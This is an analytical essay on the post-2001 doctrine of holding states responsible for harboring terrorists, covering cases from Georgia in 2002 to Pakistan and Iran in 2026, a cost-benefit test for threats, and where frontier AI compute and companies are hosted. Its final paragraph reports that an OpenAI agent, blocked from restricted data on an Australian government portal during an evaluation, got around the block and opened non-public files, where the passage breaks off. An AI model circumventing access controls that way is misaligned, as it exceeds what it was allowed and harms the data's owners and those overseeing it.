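The war may have changed how likely a host thinks punishment is. Suppose sheltering a group is worth 5 percent of the value of staying in power. The host should then refuse if it thinks the chance of such an overthrow is above about 6 percent. The United States overthrew the Taliban only after a mass attack, so the host also has to estimate the chance that its guests will commit one. If it thinks that chance is 10 percent and is sure an invasion would follow, it should turn the group away. If it thinks an invasion would follow only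 half the time, the overall risk is 5 percent and it can let the group in.

Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that bin Laden may have taken the American withdrawals from Beirut after 1983 and from Somalia after 1993 as signs of weakness, and they cite Robert Jervis's view that a reputation for weakness is hard to change. Other scholars doubt that reputation matters so much. Daryl Press, for example, argued that leaders judge a threat mainly by the other side's present power and interests. On that view, the retreat from Kabul should matter less to a host than whether the United States has aircraft within range and a strong reason to use them. American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, less than four years after the retreat.

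Governments that host terrorists may now expect air strikes rather than invasion, as they did when Clinton attacked al-Qaeda's camps in 1998. The Taliban were driven from power in 2001 for harboring al-Qaeda, yet within a year of the American withdrawal in 2021 they were hosting its leader in central Kabul.

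## Governments that copied the doctrine

By the time the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, other governments had been repeating Bush's threat for almost twenty years, some citing him or Resolution 1373 directly. They wanted the freedom of action that the United States had claimed in 2001, and they used it against hosts as different as Georgia, Qatar and the Taliban.

### Russia and Georgia, 2002

Vladimir Putin made a similar threat against Georgia on the first anniversary of September 11. Russian troops were fighting separatists in Chechnya, and some of the rebels had crossed the mountains into Georgia's Pankisi Gorge. *Letter dated 11 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 2002), sent by Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, conveyed Putin's statement to the secretary-general. Putin set no deadline, but he said Russia would reserve the right to act in self-defense unless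 Georgia secured the border, obeyed Resolution 1373 and stopped the rebels' raids.

Putin also demanded that Georgia extradite men who, he said, had helped prepare the September 11 attacks or had bombed apartment buildings in Russia. He said Russia knew "with absolute accuracy" that they were in Georgia, but he gave no names and attached no evidence.

Russia had apparently already used force. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2002) noted that monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had verified Russian strikes on Georgian territory that August. Moscow denied the strikes.

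Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, replied in a letter that his ambassador delivered to the United Nations (Adamia, 2002, *Identical letters dated 15 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Georgia*). He wrote that Russia had no claim to self-defense because Georgia had not attacked it, and that most of the armed men were Russian citizens whom the Russian army had driven over the border. He also recalled that Chechen fighters had joined a war against Georgia in 1992 and 1993 with help from Russia's special services, and that Moscow had then disclaimed responsibility for "volunteers." He invited OSCE experts, including Russians, to visit any site at any time.

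Shevardnadze's account was incomplete. Nichol (2003), a Congressional Research Service analyst, wrote in *Georgia's Pankisi Gorge* that Georgia had tolerated former Chechen fighters in the gorge as long as they kept quiet, and that some Georgians may have seen the refugees there as leverage against Russia. The government also had little control over the gorge. Early in 2003 Georgian officials released evidence of about 600 Chechen rebels and 80 to 100 foreign fighters, and other reports described at least two training camps. By then Shevardnadze had admitted to "a big mistake" in ignoring the terrorist threat. Putin had been right that armed fighters had a sanctuary in the gorge, though none of this confirmed his claim about the planners of September 11.

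Bush had said in February 2002 that there were some al-Qaeda members in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge. His administration still declared its "unequivocal opposition" to Russian military action in Georgia. It preferred to help the host government, and was spending $64 million to train up to 2,000 Georgian troops. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin accepts U.S. military entry in Georgia* quoted a Moscow analyst who complained that Russia had become "a prisoner of its own rhetoric" and had given the Americans a reason to move in by equating Chechen rebels with al-Qaeda.

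Georgia sent forces into the gorge in late August and stepped up the operation after Putin's threat. In October the two presidents agreed to cooperate on the border, and Russia did not invade. Many or most of the fighters had left by then, some for Russia. The threat probably made Georgia act faster, though American training and advice also encouraged it to act. Georgia was nearly the kind of host Terranova later wanted to protect, one that could not control its territory but accepted help. But it had not accepted the joint operations that Russia had been proposing since 1999.

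### Colombia and Ecuador, 2008

Just after midnight on March 1, 2008, Colombian aircraft bombed a jungle camp 1,800 metres inside Ecuador. The camp belonged to the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), guerrillas who had been fighting the Colombian state since the 1960s. The bombs killed Raúl Reyes, the FARC's second-in-command. Colombian troops then flew in by helicopter and took away his body and several computers.

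Colombia's president, Álvaro Uribe, first told Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, that Colombian forces had crossed the border in hot pursuit after a fight that began in Colombia. Colombian officers, however, told investigators from the Organization of American States that they had planned to bomb a camp in Colombia, learned at 10:30 that evening that Reyes was on the Ecuadorian side, and decided to bomb both places. The investigators' report, *Informe de la Comisión de la OEA que visitó Ecuador y Colombia* (2008), put the dead at 24. Ecuadorian officials had found some of them in their underwear.

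Colombia justified the raid as self-defense, according to the American Society of International Law's note *Colombia's Use of Force in Ecuador Against a Terrorist Organization*. At the Organization of American States, its ambassador cited the duty in Resolution 1373 to deny terrorists refuge and accused Ecuador and Venezuela of working with the FARC. He handed out material from the captured computers. Interpol later found no sign that Colombia had altered the files, but it did not check whether their contents were true. Even if the contents were true, Colombia got the files by raiding the camp, so they cannot have been its reason for the raid.

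On March 5, the member states agreed in the OAS's *CP/RES. 930 (1632/08)* (2008) that Colombia had violated Ecuador's sovereignty, and reaffirmed that no state may use force on another's territory "on any grounds whatsoever." They described the guerrillas as "clandestinely encamped," which assumes that Ecuador was not knowingly sheltering them. Two weeks later the foreign ministers "rejected" the raid, though Ecuador had wanted them to condemn it. MercoPress' *Ecuador and Colombia express satisfaction with OAS resolution* (2008) reported that they also recorded Colombia's apology and its pledge never to carry out such a raid again, and repeated that all members must combat irregular armed groups.

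The United States backed Colombia. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008) reproduces a confidential American cable showing that Washington refused to join any text condemning the raid. American diplomats disputed that Colombia had broken the law and urged it to cite self-defense in the resolution. The Colombians refused because Uribe had already apologized and they feared that doing so might help the FARC gain belligerent status, or recognition as a party to a war. Jinks had raised a similar worry about al-Qaeda prisoners.

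The raid turned out fairly well for Colombia, which killed Reyes and captured his files. Colombia apologized, but its quarrel with Ecuador was long, and Ecuador did not fully restore relations until late 2010. Some Colombians thought even the apology was unnecessary. The jurist Nieto Navia defended the raid as lawful in *“Operation Fenix” of the Colombian Military Forces Not Violated Ecuadorian Sovereignty*.

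### India and Pakistan, 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to take part in a neutral investigation. On May 7 India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan, including Muridke and Bahawalpur, long known as the bases of two militant groups. Pakistan retaliated, India struck Pakistani airbases, and the two sides stopped fighting on May 10.

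Two days later Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced three rules, which his official website, PMIndia, published in English. India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not give in to "nuclear blackmail," and would "not differentiate between the government sponsoring terrorism and the masterminds of terrorism."

Modi's third rule sounds like Bush's doctrine, but "sponsoring" is narrower than "harbor" and might leave out a government that merely failed to act. In July, Modi used broader wording in a speech to parliament, also on PMIndia, saying that "the state that shelters them" would face severe consequences too.

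Modi's main evidence of sponsorship was that senior Pakistani officers had attended the funerals of men killed in the Indian strikes. Their attendance suggests sympathy, and perhaps a long relationship, but it does not show that the officers ordered the Pahalgam attack or knew of it beforehand. When opposition politicians asked for proof that the gunmen were Pakistani, Modi replied that Pakistan was asking for the same thing.

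India's first strikes distinguished between the militants and the state. By Modi's account, the Indian military told Pakistan's within minutes that it had hit its targets and was finished, and India attacked airbases only after Pakistan hit back. He seems to have wanted to threaten Pakistan with shared guilt without immediately acting on the threat, which is understandable when both countries have nuclear weapons.

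Modi told parliament that only three of the 193 members of the United Nations had issued statements supporting Pakistan. That may be right, but most governments had urged both countries to show restraint, which falls well short of endorsing his doctrine. India and Pakistan both claimed to have won, and Modi said that no world leader had asked India to stop, while President Trump repeatedly took credit for the ceasefire.

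### Israel and Qatar, 2025

On September 9, 2025, Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha, Qatar. Hamas had led the October 7, 2023 attack on Israel, which killed about 1,200 people. According to L'Orient Today's *Netanyahu threatens Qatar and any country 'harboring terrorists'* (2025), the leaders were discussing a ceasefire proposal that Trump had written and Israel had approved.

Israel has copied the doctrine more openly than any other government. *Netanyahu warns Qatar against harboring Hamas; Al-Thani rebukes PM*, by Eichner, reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu recalled America's promise after September 11 to hunt down the terrorists wherever they were, and the Security Council's subsequent ban on governments harboring them. He said Israel had done "exactly what America did" in Afghanistan and in the raid on bin Laden. He also said that Qatar and other hosts must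 expel Hamas's leaders or put them on trial, and that if they did not, Israel would deal with the leaders itself.

Netanyahu was right that Resolution 1373 forbids safe haven, but it does not authorize anyone to bomb a host that provides one. Bush presented his demands to the Taliban before the bombing, whereas Netanyahu publicly told Qatar to expel or prosecute its guests the day after the strike. Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, gave another reason for the strike, saying in London that Israel had to "remove some of the people" who would not accept a deal. That is an argument for killing negotiators regardless of who hosts them.

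Qatar hosted Hamas openly. Its prime minister, Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, said that Israel and the United States knew all about the meetings, which were part of Qatar's work as a mediator, and that this could not count as harboring. Qatar has long said that it let Hamas open its Doha office in 2012 at Washington's request. Israel had allowed Qatari money into Gaza for years. It also kept using the Qatari channel for almost two years after October 7, which weakens the reply Netanyahu would make, that the attack ended any such tolerance.

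The strike killed lower-ranking Hamas members and a Qatari security officer, but Hamas said its top leaders survived. *Netanyahu invokes 9/11 to justify Qatar strike and threatens further attacks* (Washington Examiner, 2025) reported that Trump called the attack "unacceptable" and demanded that Netanyahu not repeat it. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East. On September 11 the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strike without naming Israel.

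At the end of the month Netanyahu telephoned Al Thani from the White House and apologized. Trump signed an executive order under which the United States would regard any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to US peace and security. A later president can revoke the order, so it is weaker than a treaty, but it gave Qatar more protection than it had before the strike. Qatar continued to mediate, and a ceasefire began in Gaza in October.

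### Pakistan and the Taliban, 2026

On February 22, 2026, nine months after India bombed Pakistan for sponsoring terrorists, Pakistan bombed Afghanistan for sheltering militants. Pakistan said it had struck camps of the Pakistani Taliban and other groups. The Afghan Taliban said the bombs had hit civilian targets, including a religious school, and attacked Pakistani border positions four days later. On February 27, Pakistan struck Kabul, Kandahar and a border province. De Ruiter (2026), in *Pakistan declares 'open war' with Afghanistan and launches strikes on Kabul*, reported that Pakistan's defense minister accused the Afghan Taliban of "exporting terrorism" and turning Afghanistan into a colony of India.

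Pakistan had a stronger case than some other accusers. *Why Did Pakistan Announce “Open War” Against the Taliban?* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, judged that the Pakistani Taliban had at least a safe haven in Afghanistan. The Pakistani Taliban had pledged allegiance to the Afghan Taliban and fought beside them against the Americans. *Afghanistan and Pakistan are facing ‘open war’. De-escalation is needed* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, was more cautious. It called the degree of complicity contested and suggested that the Afghan Taliban might be unable to control the militants, though it also reported that attacks in Pakistan had risen by 34 percent in 2025.

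One of the attacks Pakistan cited, the February bombing of a Shiite mosque in Islamabad that killed at least 40 people, fits the harboring doctrine badly. The so-called Islamic State claimed responsibility, and its regional branch is at war with the Taliban. The Taliban may have failed to stop the group, but they were hardly sheltering it.

Pakistan went beyond the militants' camps and put pressure on the regime by bombing Kabul and Kandahar, where the Taliban's supreme leader lives. CSIS doubted that the Taliban would give in, because a crackdown might split the movement and drive some of the Pakistani Taliban to join the Islamic State, and the Taliban had always put their own unity first. In Pearlman and Atzili's terms, the Taliban lack the cohesion to comply. Pakistan had also shut the border and suspended trade in October, and Chatham House suggested reopening the border in return for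 a Taliban promise to act against the sanctuaries.

Qatar and Turkey had brokered a ceasefire after an earlier round of fighting in October 2025, but it did not hold. This time Trump saw no need to mediate, because "Pakistan is doing terrifically well." CSIS expected the fighting to die down soon, but on March 4 Chatham House still saw no sign that it would.

The Taliban denied everything, as Pakistan had when the United States accused it of sheltering them.

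### Iran and the hosts of American forces, 2026

Iran extended the idea from hosts of armed groups to hosts of a foreign army. On August 30, 2026, during its conflict with the United States, American forces struck two launchers on an Iranian island near the Strait of Hormuz and killed two people. Iran announced attacks on sites that American forces used in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. The next day, Iran's military warned that it would strike any site from which the United States launched attacks on Iran. It accused Washington of still using the region's territory, airspace and facilities despite assurances from some governments there, and said that it respected its neighbors' sovereignty (Chouiref 2026).

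Iran's claim has a legal basis older than the harboring doctrine. In 1974 the United Nations General Assembly defined aggression to include a state letting another state use its territory to commit aggression against a third. Iran would have to show that the American strikes were aggression, which the United States would dispute. But an air base is easier to identify than a militant's hiding place, and Iran would not have to attribute a private group's acts to a state.

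Host governments would struggle to do what Iran expects of them. Jordan and the Emirates depend on the United States for much of their defense. The Taliban could in principle have expelled al-Qaeda, but a small government would find it very hard to expel the American air force in the middle of a war. By Iran's account, its earlier warnings and the assurances it received had not stopped the attacks.

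The warning also leaves Iran room to decide what counts as a site used for attacks. Iran could argue that a commercial data center handling American military traffic is one of the "facilities" behind the strikes, though this is a harder case than a runway, which clearly counts.

### Whether copying made the rule accepted

| Accuser and host | Charge against the host | Evidence offered | Force used | Reaction and result |
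|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Georgia, 2002 | Left a rebel sanctuary alone | Putin's word; later findings partly supported him | Air strikes that Russia denied; threat of more | The US opposed it; Georgia cracked down, but most rebels escaped |
| Colombia and Ecuador, 2008 | Gave the FARC refuge | Files captured in the raid | Bombing and a ground raid on one camp | The OAS rejected it, the US did not; Colombia apologized |
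| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Sponsored militants | Officers at militants' funerals | Missiles at militant sites, then airbases | Calls for restraint; a ceasefire after four days |
| Israel and Qatar, 2025 | Sheltered and financed Hamas | Hamas's open presence in Doha | One air strike | Condemnation; Israel apologized and the US gave Qatar a guarantee |
| Pakistan and the Taliban, 2026 | Sheltered the Pakistani Taliban and others | Attacks inside Pakistan | Strikes on camps, then on Kabul and Kandahar | The US declined to mediate; no sign of calm by March 4 |
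| Iran and Jordan and the Emirates, 2026 | Let US forces attack from their territory | The US strikes | Announced attacks on sites US forces used | US operations had continued despite earlier warnings |

These cases can support the view that the 2001 rule is becoming customary law. Two days after the Colombian raid, *Colombia's Incursion into Ecuador and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Opinio Juris, 2008) asked whether the governments' statements would add to state practice on theories that allow force against harboring states. Since then, both friends and enemies of the United States have made similar claims, and most have faced few consequences. No one imposed serious sanctions on Colombia or India for these strikes.

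The accused governments' replies also support this argument. Georgia said it was dealing with the problem, Ecuador said it condemned the FARC's methods and was helping to control the border, Qatar said mediation was not harboring, and the Taliban said they were not involved. None of them claimed a right to shelter people who attack other countries. If even the accused accept the duty not to shelter attackers, the dispute is only about whether they broke it.

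This shows that governments accept the duty, which Resolution 1373 had already made binding, but not that they accept a right to bomb states that breach it. Colombia and Israel both apologized, and Colombia promised not to do it again, which would be unusual for a state exercising a right. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by pleading an exception, it confirms the rule. The self-defense pleas in these cases would then confirm the old ban on force, even though the states making them had carried out bombings.

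The count of state practice also depends on which states' reactions lawyers include. An analysis on DIPublico, an international law website, criticized a survey of state practice for mentioning the Colombian raid only in a footnote, misspelling the country's name and never discussing the raid's implications. Leaving out the raid also leaves out the reaction of a whole region, because the foreign ministers of the Americas met over it and rejected the incursion.

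Governments have also been inconsistent in ways that are hard to reconcile with a shared rule. Russia threatened Georgia in 2002 and condemned the United States for using a similar argument in Syria in 2014. Pakistan protested against India's strikes in 2025 and carried out its own the next year. The United States backed Colombia, whose evidence against Ecuador came from the raid itself, and opposed Russia, whose claim about armed men in the gorge was largely correct. There are some respectable reasons for the difference, since Georgia was accepting help, Russia was threatening more strikes, and Colombia had apologized within days. But it probably mattered at least as much that Colombia and Georgia were both American partners.

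The accusing governments also judged their own charges. Georgia and Pakistan proposed outside investigations, but Russia and India chose not to rely on them. The OAS sent its commission to Ecuador only after the raid. Colombia could argue that it had no time for an investigation, since it had only a few hours to act on its information about Reyes, who was two kilometres over the border. That argument is weaker for India, which waited two weeks after Pahalgam, and for Israel, which had known for years where Hamas had its office.

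The governments that copied the doctrine also set a looser standard for when to use force. The United States went to war after an attack that killed nearly three thousand people, and it published a list of demands first. India acted after 26 deaths, and Colombia was not responding to any particular new attack. But none of these governments set out to occupy the host state or install a new regime. Pakistan came closest to attacking the regime itself. They mostly used Bush's language to justify limited strikes like those Clinton ordered in 1998.

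The view that each state judges its own case seems to fit this record better. The strikes have made it more normal to accuse a host in the language of 2001, and perhaps easier to bomb a group on its territory. They have not produced an agreed test of guilt that an accusing government would accept when another government applied it to them.

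## Why force fell on weak hosts, and where frontier AI is hosted

Most governments that copied Bush's doctrine used it against weaker states, and so did the United States. The Taliban are the only government Washington has overthrown chiefly for harboring terrorists, and they had a handful of old aircraft and no ally willing to fight for them. Washington responded to other hosts of al-Qaeda with aid, sanctions or private complaints. But the hosts also differed in what they had done and how they answered American demands, so the Taliban's weakness alone may not explain why Washington attacked them.

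### Five hosts compared

Germany contrasts most sharply with Afghanistan. Three of the four hijacker pilots had belonged to a circle of students in Hamburg. German intelligence officers had watched one of their associates without discovering the plot, and until 2002 German law did not make it a crime to belong to a terrorist organization based abroad. After the attacks, German police opened a large investigation, and in 2003 a Hamburg court convicted Mounir el-Motassadeq, a friend of the pilots. A federal court overturned the verdict a year later, partly because the United States would not let the judges question Ramzi bin al-Shibh, whom it was holding prisoner. Motassadeq was sentenced to 15 years in 2007.

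| Host | What it did | How it answered Washington | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taliban Afghanistan | Protected al-Qaeda's leaders and camps | Refused to hand them over | Overthrew the regime |
| Pakistan | Backed the Taliban; later left the Haqqani network alone | Accepted seven demands in a day, met some | Paid it, later cut the money; attacked militants on its soil |
| Saudi Arabia | Tolerated fundraising | Did little until al-Qaeda attacked it in 2003 | Pressed it quietly |
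| Iran | Detained, then apparently sheltered, al-Qaeda leaders | Deported some, surrendered none | Imposed sanctions and broke off talks |
| Germany | Missed the plotters | Cooperated at once | Shared police work |

The innocent explanation for this pattern is cooperation. It fits the autumn of 2001 well, because a government that wants suspects arrested has no reason to bomb a country whose police are already arresting them. It fits later years less well, since Pakistan left the Haqqani network alone while the network killed American soldiers, and the United States still did not attack the Pakistani state.

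Hosts that are willing to act against an armed group sometimes get bombed too. In the spring of 2026 Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, offered to negotiate with Israel over disarming Hezbollah. Israel continued a campaign that destroyed at least eight bridges over the Litani River, according to New Lines Magazine's *Does Israel Prefer Weak Neighbors?* (2026), and Netanyahu did not tell his cabinet to open talks until April. Israel said Hezbollah moved weapons over the bridges, and it could reasonably doubt that Aoun was able to deliver what he offered, but that meant his willingness counted for little.

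Nuclear weapons cannot be the main explanation, since Pakistan was the only one of the five that had them, and Washington did not invade Saudi Arabia, Iran or Germany either. The weapons probably ruled out an invasion of Pakistan or a campaign against its army, but they did not protect it completely. Pakistan already had them when Musharraf decided in 2001 that he could not resist the United States. From 2004 the CIA carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas, at first with the government's quiet consent.

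An alliance can protect even a very weak host, because a powerful ally can restrain another state's attack. In the 2006 war, Israel's army wanted to make the Lebanese state its main target. Atzili wrote that the Israeli government rejected this as official policy mostly because of pressure from Washington, which wanted to limit the damage to its ally, Lebanese Prime Minister Fouad Siniora. The army did much of it anyway. Alliance does not explain Iran's case, however, and Pakistan was under American sanctions on September 10, 2001, and became an ally by giving in to American demands.

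Pakistan's usefulness is easier to test as an explanation because it changed over time. As American troops left Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's roads less and cut the aid. Usefulness therefore probably explains why the aid had continued, but it cannot be what prevented a war, because Washington did not attack Pakistan after the cuts either.

The likely harm to the attacker is the explanation that fits the widest range of cases. Iran was hostile, had no nuclear weapons and was little use to Washington, yet for years it kept al-Qaeda leaders on its soil without an American attack on its government. In the 2000s such an attack would have exposed American troops in Iraq to nearby Iranian militias. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites only in June 2025, after Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah. A larger war followed in 2026, and an Israeli analyst told New Lines Magazine that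 Israel clearly hoped it would bring down the regime. Neither attack was a punishment for sheltering al-Qaeda. Still, they suggest that the likely harm to an attacker had protected Iran earlier, and they show that a fairly strong state without nuclear weapons isn't safe once that harm seems to have fallen.

Five cases are too few to reliably separate five overlapping explanations. A host may cooperate because it fears attack, in which case the threat worked without force. Nuclear weapons, allies and roads useful to the attacker all mean the attacker would lose more by going to war. I would therefore put most weight on the attacker's expected losses, with cooperation a close second for 2001 itself.

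### The credibility condition

Trager and Zagorcheva's test, that carrying out a threat must leave the threatening state no worse off than doing nothing, comes down to an inequality:

p × H > C

p is the chance that carrying out the threat stops the harm, H is the harm the coercing state would otherwise suffer, and C is the cost of carrying out the threat, including whatever the host does in return. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units. H is 100 in every row. A nuclear exchange has a cost of 10,000, so C for a nuclear-armed host includes 10,000 times the chance of an exchange.

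| Host and action | p | p × H | C | Worth carrying out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak host, overthrow the regime | 0.5 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Nuclear-armed host, full war | 0.5 | 50 | 60 + 5% of 10,000 = 560 | No |
| Nuclear-armed host, limited strike | 0.2 | 20 | 5 + 0.1% of 10,000 = 15 | Yes, narrowly |
| Host that cannot control the group, air strikes | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | No |

Full war on the nuclear-armed host would make sense only if H were above 1,120. Overthrowing the weak host stops making sense if H falls below 60. Between 1998 and 2001, Washington treated the Taliban roughly as if H were below 60. The September 11 attacks raised H, though the Taliban's conduct as hosts had hardly changed.

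The host's guilt is not one of the terms, but it can matter indirectly. Allies help more readily against an obviously guilty host, which lowers C, and a host that chose to take a group in can often throw it out, which raises p. Still, a blameless weak state may face the same threat as a guilty one, while a guilty nuclear power may face none. Leaders do not always calculate like this, since the last row roughly describes Lebanon, where Israel has attacked repeatedly.

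India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 cast doubt on the rule that nuclear-armed hosts are safe, since they hit targets deep in Pakistan's most populous province. But the first round was limited. India said it had struck nine militant sites, and it sent no ground troops and spared Pakistan's military. India's defense attaché in Indonesia later told a seminar that the air force had lost aircraft because political leaders had barred it from attacking Pakistani military sites and air defenses. The Indian embassy said the press had taken his remarks out of context.

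India had escalated to this in steps. In 2016 it sent commandos across the line that divides Kashmir, and in 2019 it bombed a site near Balakot, in Pakistan proper. Neither crisis ended in nuclear use, so each may have persuaded Indian leaders that the danger was smaller than they had thought. They may have been right, or lucky. In the third row of the table, doubling the chance of a nuclear exchange to 0.2 percent raises C to 25, and the strike is no longer worth it, but nobody can tell a 0.1 percent chance from a 0.2 percent chance. A strike small enough to be safe may also be too small to make the host change its conduct.

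### Where the companies and the computers are

Anyone who wanted to hold states answerable for dangerous AI would have to start with the United States and China. Companies train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker run by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, or compute, has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), measured the performance of large clusters and gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent. The two use different methods, so China's share has not necessarily fallen.

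Ownership is just as concentrated. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it in other countries.

The companies that build the models are in the same two countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch's data, found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute for the frontier models in Epoch's database. Chinese companies are closer to the frontier than China's share of chips would suggest. In Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7 percent as of March 2026.

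The other hosts are small, though some have large plans. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted in June 2026 that Gulf states were offering energy and capital to attract developers, while limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were slowing American projects. A 2025 list from Epoch AI includes planned sites in the Gulf, France, India and South Korea. Some of these sites may never open.

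| Host | What it hosts or plans | What an attacker would face |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 percent of AI compute since 2022; most leading companies | Nuclear weapons and the strongest military |
| China | About 10 percent, plus data centers it rents abroad | Nuclear weapons and a very large military |
| France | A planned 1-gigawatt campus linked to the French company Mistral | Its own nuclear weapons and NATO |
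| South Korea | A few notable models; a planned 3-gigawatt cluster | A defense treaty with the United States |
| United Arab Emirates | A planned 5-gigawatt campus with American partners | American forces based there |
| Malaysia | Data centers that Chinese companies rent | A modest military and no nuclear-armed guarantor |

Awkwardly, the two states with by far the most to answer for also have the highest C in the inequality. Both could comply if they chose to. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), the American government temporarily restricted access to one of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and China can steer its companies through model registration, procurement and the allocation of compute. In Pearlman and Atzili's terms, both states are strong hosts, able to comply or refuse.

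A threat against Malaysia or the Emirates would be much less risky than one against the United States or China, and the Malaysian and Emirati governments could comply, as Lebanon's could not in 2006. A data center is a large building that uses a lot of power and can't be moved secretly across a border. But only about 18 percent of the compute is outside the United States and China, and much of that belongs to American companies or is rented by Chinese ones. Pressure on the other host countries would prevent little harm unless the danger came from one particular cluster.

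A large enough H could justify the threat on paper, but I doubt it would make the threat credible in practice. If a company were about to build something that might kill millions of people everywhere, a government might accept even the risk of a nuclear exchange. In the invented numbers, an H of 2,000 makes p × H equal to 1,000, well above the 560 assigned to a full war. But the host would have to believe that the coercing government really thought the harm was that large, while experts still disagree about it. The host could easily decide that a rival was using safety as a pretext to slow its companies down. The Cairo Review essay describes a version of this problem. The more strongly American companies argue that frontier AI is dangerous, the stronger the case for denying it to China, and the more Beijing sees those companies as part of an American security project.

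### What could change the picture

A state can coerce a country that imports chips by withholding them, which costs far less than a war. The United States used this leverage in a Commerce Department rule targeting remote access to GPUs, which took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies may not buy the best American chips, so they had been renting them in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented compute at about a fifth of China's total. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast a share of 24 percent by the end of the year, with about three-quarters of the rented compute in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

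The rule applies first to sellers and data centers. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world needs a license if the data center gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sellers also need licenses to ship to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. For these licenses, officials will weigh how effective each country's export controls are and how well it coordinates enforcement with Washington, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

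The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), from a small news outlet, reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or trade blacklisting. If so, this is very close to Byman's idea of punishing toleration with graded penalties, applied to states that host AI hardware. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the department maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, though its earlier rule never expressly said so. That position treats past conduct more harshly than Bush did in 2001, when he implied that governments could drop old ties to terrorists without penalty.

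Malaysia already seems to be tightening oversight. Shortly before the rule came out, its trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. It is less certain how hard Washington will press. The rule exempts compute used only to recommend content to customers. ChinaTalk points out that the operator of the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of the rented chips are, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The rule also leaves out data centers inside the United States, at least for now, so a Chinese company that loses its chips in Johor could try renting some in Virginia.

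The same dependence gives Washington some leverage over China. Epoch AI estimates that China is more than twice as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply, and that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. However, withholding chips mostly slows China's companies, and the rule does not require Beijing to restrain anyone. ChinaTalk's model suggests that each 10 percent of China's rented compute that the rule blocks would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

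Sabotage would lower C much as a limited strike does, and some strategists have based a proposal on it. A saboteur who stays hidden may escape retaliation, but then the host doesn't know whose demand it is supposed to meet.

Great powers can also coerce their own allies, whereas in 2001 friendship with Washington shielded Germany and Saudi Arabia. Washington was not going to bomb Riyadh, but it loses little by refusing a license, so that threat is believable. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule requires licenses for the United Arab Emirates, apart from certain preapproved buyers, and immediately disrupts Israeli chip designers that lack approved status. Both countries are close American partners. The Emirates' alliance with Washington keeps other states from threatening them but leaves them more exposed to pressure from Washington itself.

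No one has comparable leverage over the United States. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, but Taiwan relies on American arms and is unlikely to cut off the American supply. China has come closest, by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need, which helped bring Washington to a trade truce in autumn 2025. Beijing used that leverage for relief from tariffs and export controls, and did not ask for limits on what American AI companies could build.

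## Whether hosting a frontier AI company is like harboring terrorists

If China ever demanded limits on what American AI companies build, it would have to explain why Washington should answer for those companies, and the harboring doctrine offers a ready explanation. In 2001 the United States argued that the Taliban were sheltering a dangerous group, knew it, could have acted against it, and refused when told to. No American official listed these four conditions as a test, but Bush's speeches, the October 7 letter to the Security Council and the 2002 Strategy together contain all of them. The conditions can be applied to two disputes from September 2026, in which Australia and the United States each accused foreign AI companies of misconduct and had to decide how much to blame the companies' governments.

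### The intrusion into an Australian portal

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, for example by searching websites and running code. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which its models looked for information about Australia, according to Mediafax's *Premierul Australiei acuză un agent de inteligență artificială al OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on the news agency AFP. When the portal blocked the agent from some restricted data, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files.

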